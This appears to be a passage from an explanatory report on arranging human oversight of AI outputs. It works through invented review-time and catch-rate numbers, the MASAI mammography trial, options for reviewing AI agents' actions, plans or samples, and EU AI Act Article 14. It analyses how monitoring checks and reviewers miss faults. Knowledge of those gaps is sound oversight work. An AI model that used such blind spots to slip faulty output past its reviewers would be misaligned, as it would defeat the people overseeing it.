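Review would need separate curves for missed faults and false alarms. The invented numbers below illustrate how an employer could use the curve for missed faults to set a time limit. They assume that 50 of 1,000 items are faulty and that reviewers use all the time they get.

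| Seconds per item | Faults caught | Extra review time for each additional catch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | – |
| 40 | 39 | 37 minutes |
| 80 | 42 | 3.7 hours |
| 160 | 43 | 22 hours |

Increasing review time from 20 to 40 seconds would be worthwhile for most kinds of fault. Increasing it from 80 to 160 would make sense only if one more missed fault would do serious harm. If extra time stops helping while reviewers are still missing many faults, they need better evidence or more training.

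For tasks with no agreed answer, the researchers compared people's answers under a time limit with the same people's answers without one. In a task that did have correct answers, the share of answers that differed between the two conditions fell from 82% with a half-second limit to 3% with a five-second limit. This comparison shows when people have made up their minds, but it doesn't show whether their answers are correct.

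The original experiments used tasks that mostly took a few seconds, so nobody knows how well the method would work for contracts or clinical notes. If most of the test faults are obvious, a single curve for all of them will level off early, and a limit based on it will leave too little time for the subtle ones. Faults would also be more common in the test than in an ordinary queue, so employers should treat the time limit that works in the test as a minimum and check it with seeded faults in real work.

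## Arranging review when outputs outnumber reviewers

AI systems can produce outputs faster than an organisation can hire people to read them. A manager who can't add reviewers has to choose between a quick look at every item and a proper look at some of them. If software can pick out most of the faulty items, a proper look at the items it picks will usually find more faults than a quick look at everything. But nobody will review the faulty items that the software misses.

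### Forty hours for 10,000 outputs

Suppose a company's AI produces 10,000 outputs a day, 100 of them faulty, and its reviewers have a combined 40 hours a day to check them. If they read every output, they have about 14 seconds for each. If they catch 30% of the faulty outputs at that speed, they miss 70 a day.

Now suppose an automated check first flags 1,000 items, including 90 of the faulty ones, and the reviewers read only the flagged items, with 144 seconds for each. If the extra time raises their catch rate to 80%, they find 72 faults. The table adds a third option, in which they read 1,000 items picked at random.

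| | Time per item | Assumed catch rate | Faulty items read | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 14 s | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| 1,000 random items | 144 s | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| 1,000 flagged items | 144 s | 80% | 90 | 72 |

Reviewers who carefully read a random tenth of the outputs find fewer faults than those who rush through them all. Spending more time on each output therefore helps only if reviewers pick the outputs most likely to contain faults.

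Both catch rates are assumptions, and a company would have to measure its own to work out how good its automated check needs to be. With these rates, reading only the flagged items finds more faults if the check flags more than 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or 37.5%, of the faulty items. Choosing 1,000 items at random would include 10% of the faulty ones on average. If reviewers caught only half the faults with 144 seconds per item, the check would have to flag more than 60%. If the faults were obvious enough for reviewers to catch 70% of them in 14 seconds, it would have to flag more than 87.5%. An automated check is therefore most useful when faults take time to find.

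The check also raises the fault rate in the reviewers' queue from 1% to 9%. People miss fewer faults when faults are more common, so some of the assumed rise in the catch rate could come from the higher fault rate rather than the extra time. Reviewers would also raise fewer false alarms because they would read fewer sound items. If they wrongly rejected 5% of sound items either way, they would reject 495 when reading everything and about 46 when reading only the flagged items.

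A company can usually adjust how readily the check flags an item. Flagging more items includes more of the faulty ones but leaves less time for each, as these invented numbers show:

| Items flagged | Faulty items among them | Time per item | Assumed catch rate | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75 | 288 s | 85% | 64 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 144 s | 80% | 72 |
| 2,000 | 96 | 72 s | 65% | 62 |
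| 5,000 | 99 | 29 s | 42% | 42 |

Flagging 2,000 items instead of 1,000 puts six more faulty items in front of reviewers, but they find ten fewer faults because they have half as long for each item. A company that flags more items to be cautious may therefore need more reviewers as well.

### The items nobody opens

In the example with 1,000 flagged items, 28 faulty items still get through. Reviewers read 18 of them but miss the fault, and the other ten are among the 9,000 that nobody opens.

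That second number can grow without anyone noticing. Suppose the AI starts making a new kind of mistake and the check now flags only 50 of the 100 faulty items. Reviewers would find 40 faults a day instead of 72, and the company might conclude that its AI had improved. To tell whether the AI has improved or the check is missing more faults, reviewers have to read a random sample of the unflagged items.

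Reading a sample of 100 unflagged items a day at 144 seconds each would take four hours, leaving about 130 seconds for each flagged item. Over 20 working days, the sample would contain an average of 2.2 faults if the check worked as before and 11.1 if it missed half of all faults. Reviewers who caught 80% of the faults in the sample would find about two in the first case and nine in the second. After one week, they would have found an average of 0.4 or 2.2, a difference too small to be reliable. Even if reviewers spent a tenth of their time on the sample, the company might need a month to notice that its check had become much worse.

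The sample is less useful if people tend to miss the same faults as the check, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. If reviewers caught only 20% of the faults that the check had missed, they would find none in a month's sample about 64% of the time, even with ten getting through every day. Customer complaints and later incidents can reveal some of the faults that both miss, and so can seeded faults if they include kinds that have got past the check before.

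### One radiologist or two

Breast screening provides the best real-world test of using AI to decide where people should look. The large Swedish trial mentioned earlier, called MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI-supported version worked:

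1. The AI gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to reveal only after reading the images themselves.
4. They then cleared the woman, recalled her for tests, or referred a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

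About 7% of the women in the AI group received a score of 10. The radiologists had instructions to recall women in roughly the top 1% unless the AI was obviously wrong, but they recalled only 39% of them, so they evidently did not just follow the score.

An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women found that the reading workload was 44% lower with AI. The full count showed almost the same reduction, with 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group. These figures measure the number of readings, so the saving in time was smaller if radiologists spent longer on cases they knew nobody else would read. In Denmark's national programme, the workload fell by 33.5%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

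Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) also counted interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. These are cancers that the screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
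| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The catch rate here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers (those that appeared later). The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Most of the rise in the catch rate therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance.

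Some of the extra cancers might have appeared after the two years, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. They found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, so harmless findings probably don't account for most of the gain. The trial's main test was only whether AI support would increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and the results ruled that out.

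The trial supports using an AI's score to decide which items get more attention. It doesn't show that a company can safely leave 9,000 of 10,000 outputs unread, because a radiologist looked at every woman's mammograms and the AI's score only determined whose got a second reader. The AI's marks may also have helped the radiologists.

The ScreenTrustCAD trial comes closer to the worked example. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a plausible range of 0.93 to 1.04. But radiologists read the same mammograms for comparison, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone.

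The MASAI researchers showed radiologists the scores partly to change their expectations. They hoped high scores would lead radiologists to miss fewer cancers and low scores would lead them to raise fewer false alarms. The low-prevalence effect helps here when the score is right. But if a woman with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads her mammogram, and that radiologist expects to find nothing.

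The AI group had fewer detected invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which hints at this danger. This type of cancer can look subtle on a mammogram. The difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that did not find lower AI scores for this type. Still, a company should check its results separately for each kind of fault, since the overall catch rate can improve while the rate for one kind gets worse.

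The trial used one AI product and one manufacturer's mammography machines in one part of Sweden, and most of the radiologists were very experienced. It also had a cancer registry that revealed many of the misses within two years. Few companies have anything comparable for their AI's outputs, so they may never learn about a fault that both the check and the reviewers missed.

### Every action, only plans, or a sample

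Reviewers of AI agents are also short of time, and people disagree about how they should use it. They could approve every action, approve only plans and high-stakes steps, or read samples of what an automated check has let through.

The best argument for reviewing every action is that a person can stop a harmful one before it happens. For this reason, the EDPS considers oversight at this point potentially the most consequential kind. Reviewing every action also gives everyone the agent affects the same protection in principle.

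Few people can keep up with reviewing every action. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median review time for the fullest prompt was 33 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 actions would take about 92 hours to review. A team with 40 hours would have to rush, and people who rush through prompts may approve nearly everything, as Anthropic's testers did. The company would then have a record of human approval for every action but little protection.

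Reviewing plans takes far less time, and users seem more willing to reject a plan than a single command. Plan review can also stop a mistake before the agent builds on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents back to the first error that led to the failure. Half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run, and the failure usually became visible much later.

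But in the same study, even a perfect review of every plan would have missed most of the errors. Only 37 of the 95 errors arose while the agents were receiving the task or deciding what to do. The other 58 arose later, for example when an agent carried out an action, misread a result or checked its work.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer would probably have approved a plan to ask Alex, copy the code and start the server. Reviewing high-stakes steps would have helped only if someone had thought to count renaming an account as high-stakes.

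A review partway through the work might catch some of these errors. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. However, an AI model did the analysis, and no human reviewer took part. The study also covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful runs contain apparent evidence of an error. People who stopped every run with an apparent contradiction might raise many false alarms.

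Sampling lets reviewers examine each selected item properly. If the sample is random, they can also estimate how often the automated check misses something, which neither of the other approaches allows. The EDPS accepts sampling as a practical option when there are too many decisions to review individually, as in the distribution of welfare benefits.

A small sample offers almost no protection, though. If reviewers read 100 of 9,000 unflagged items, each fault has about a 1% chance of being in the sample, and the harm may already have happened by the time they find it. The EDPS also warns that unnoticed errors may harm people whose cases aren't sampled, especially if the system works badly for a particular group. It recommends samples that represent different groups, closer scrutiny where the risk is high or the system is unsure, and openness about how the sampling works.

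The three approaches suit different kinds of action. If a mistake can't be undone, as when an agent sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file, a person needs to review the action beforehand. If it can be undone easily, reviewing a sample later may be enough. A company could therefore run an automated check on everything, have people approve plans and irreversible steps, and sample the rest. The evidence for this combination is indirect, because none of these studies compared the three approaches on the same work.

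This combination would still fail where the check and the reviewer both miss a fault. Both are less likely to miss it if reviewers see information the check did not use, such as the list of files that actually changed.

### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and reproduced on a European Commission page, requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with suitable interface tools. The Act classifies some biometric systems and some AI in products such as medical devices as high-risk.

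Providers must enable the people who oversee a system "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, known as automation bias. Providers must also enable these people to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

Awareness of automation bias is a limited remedy, because a reviewer who knows all about it may still have 14 seconds per item and a suggestion already selected on the screen. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The provider sells the system, but the organisation that uses it usually decides how many reviewers to hire and how fast they must work. However, Article 14 allows for oversight measures that the provider identifies and the organisation carries out, so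 a provider could recommend a limit on workload.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to specifying how many reviewers are needed in its rule on remote biometric identification. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It doesn't specify how long each person must spend checking the match or how accurate they must be.

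Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product-safety laws. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

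Even after those dates, many systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling new copies of an unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The EDPS paper gives more practical advice than Article 14, but it is not binding and does not offer a legal interpretation. It says reviewers need enough time, and that the amount depends on the judgement involved. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether the driver is breaking the law.

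The EDPS recommends clear displays that encourage critical thinking and don't overload the reviewer. It warns that even the colours used to show a decision can lead people to accept it hastily. It also advises organisations to treat a system as if it decided by itself whenever staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

On authority, it says reviewers must be able to override the system without fearing consequences from their employer. The Polish job centres described earlier show why an override button is not enough. Officials there had too much work, little training and no clear guidelines on when to change the computer's category. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Fear and workload are therefore more likely explanations for the low number of changes than they would seem from the figure alone.

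Neither Article 14 nor the EDPS paper sets a minimum time per item, a maximum number of items per shift, a minimum catch rate or a limit on false alarms. In the worked example, a company that gave reviewers 14 seconds per item could teach them about automation bias and provide an override button, then argue that it had met the specific requirements on awareness and overriding. Its reviewers would still miss 70 of 100 faults. A regulator could reply that reviewers who miss that many faults are not overseeing the system effectively, but Article 14 sets no threshold for effective oversight.

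A single legal minimum would be hard to justify for tasks as different as checking a photograph and checking a medical diagnosis. Either kind of minimum would also be easy to meet without improving review. Requiring organisations to measure and publish their reviewers' results would allow for these differences. The EDPS paper describes legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal, which includes sharing the results of tests of human oversight. Such results would be useful only if they included false alarms and described the faults used in the tests.

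More detailed rules may follow. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission promises further guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements. DIN, the German standards body, has published *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard that has a separate part on human oversight. The draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026.
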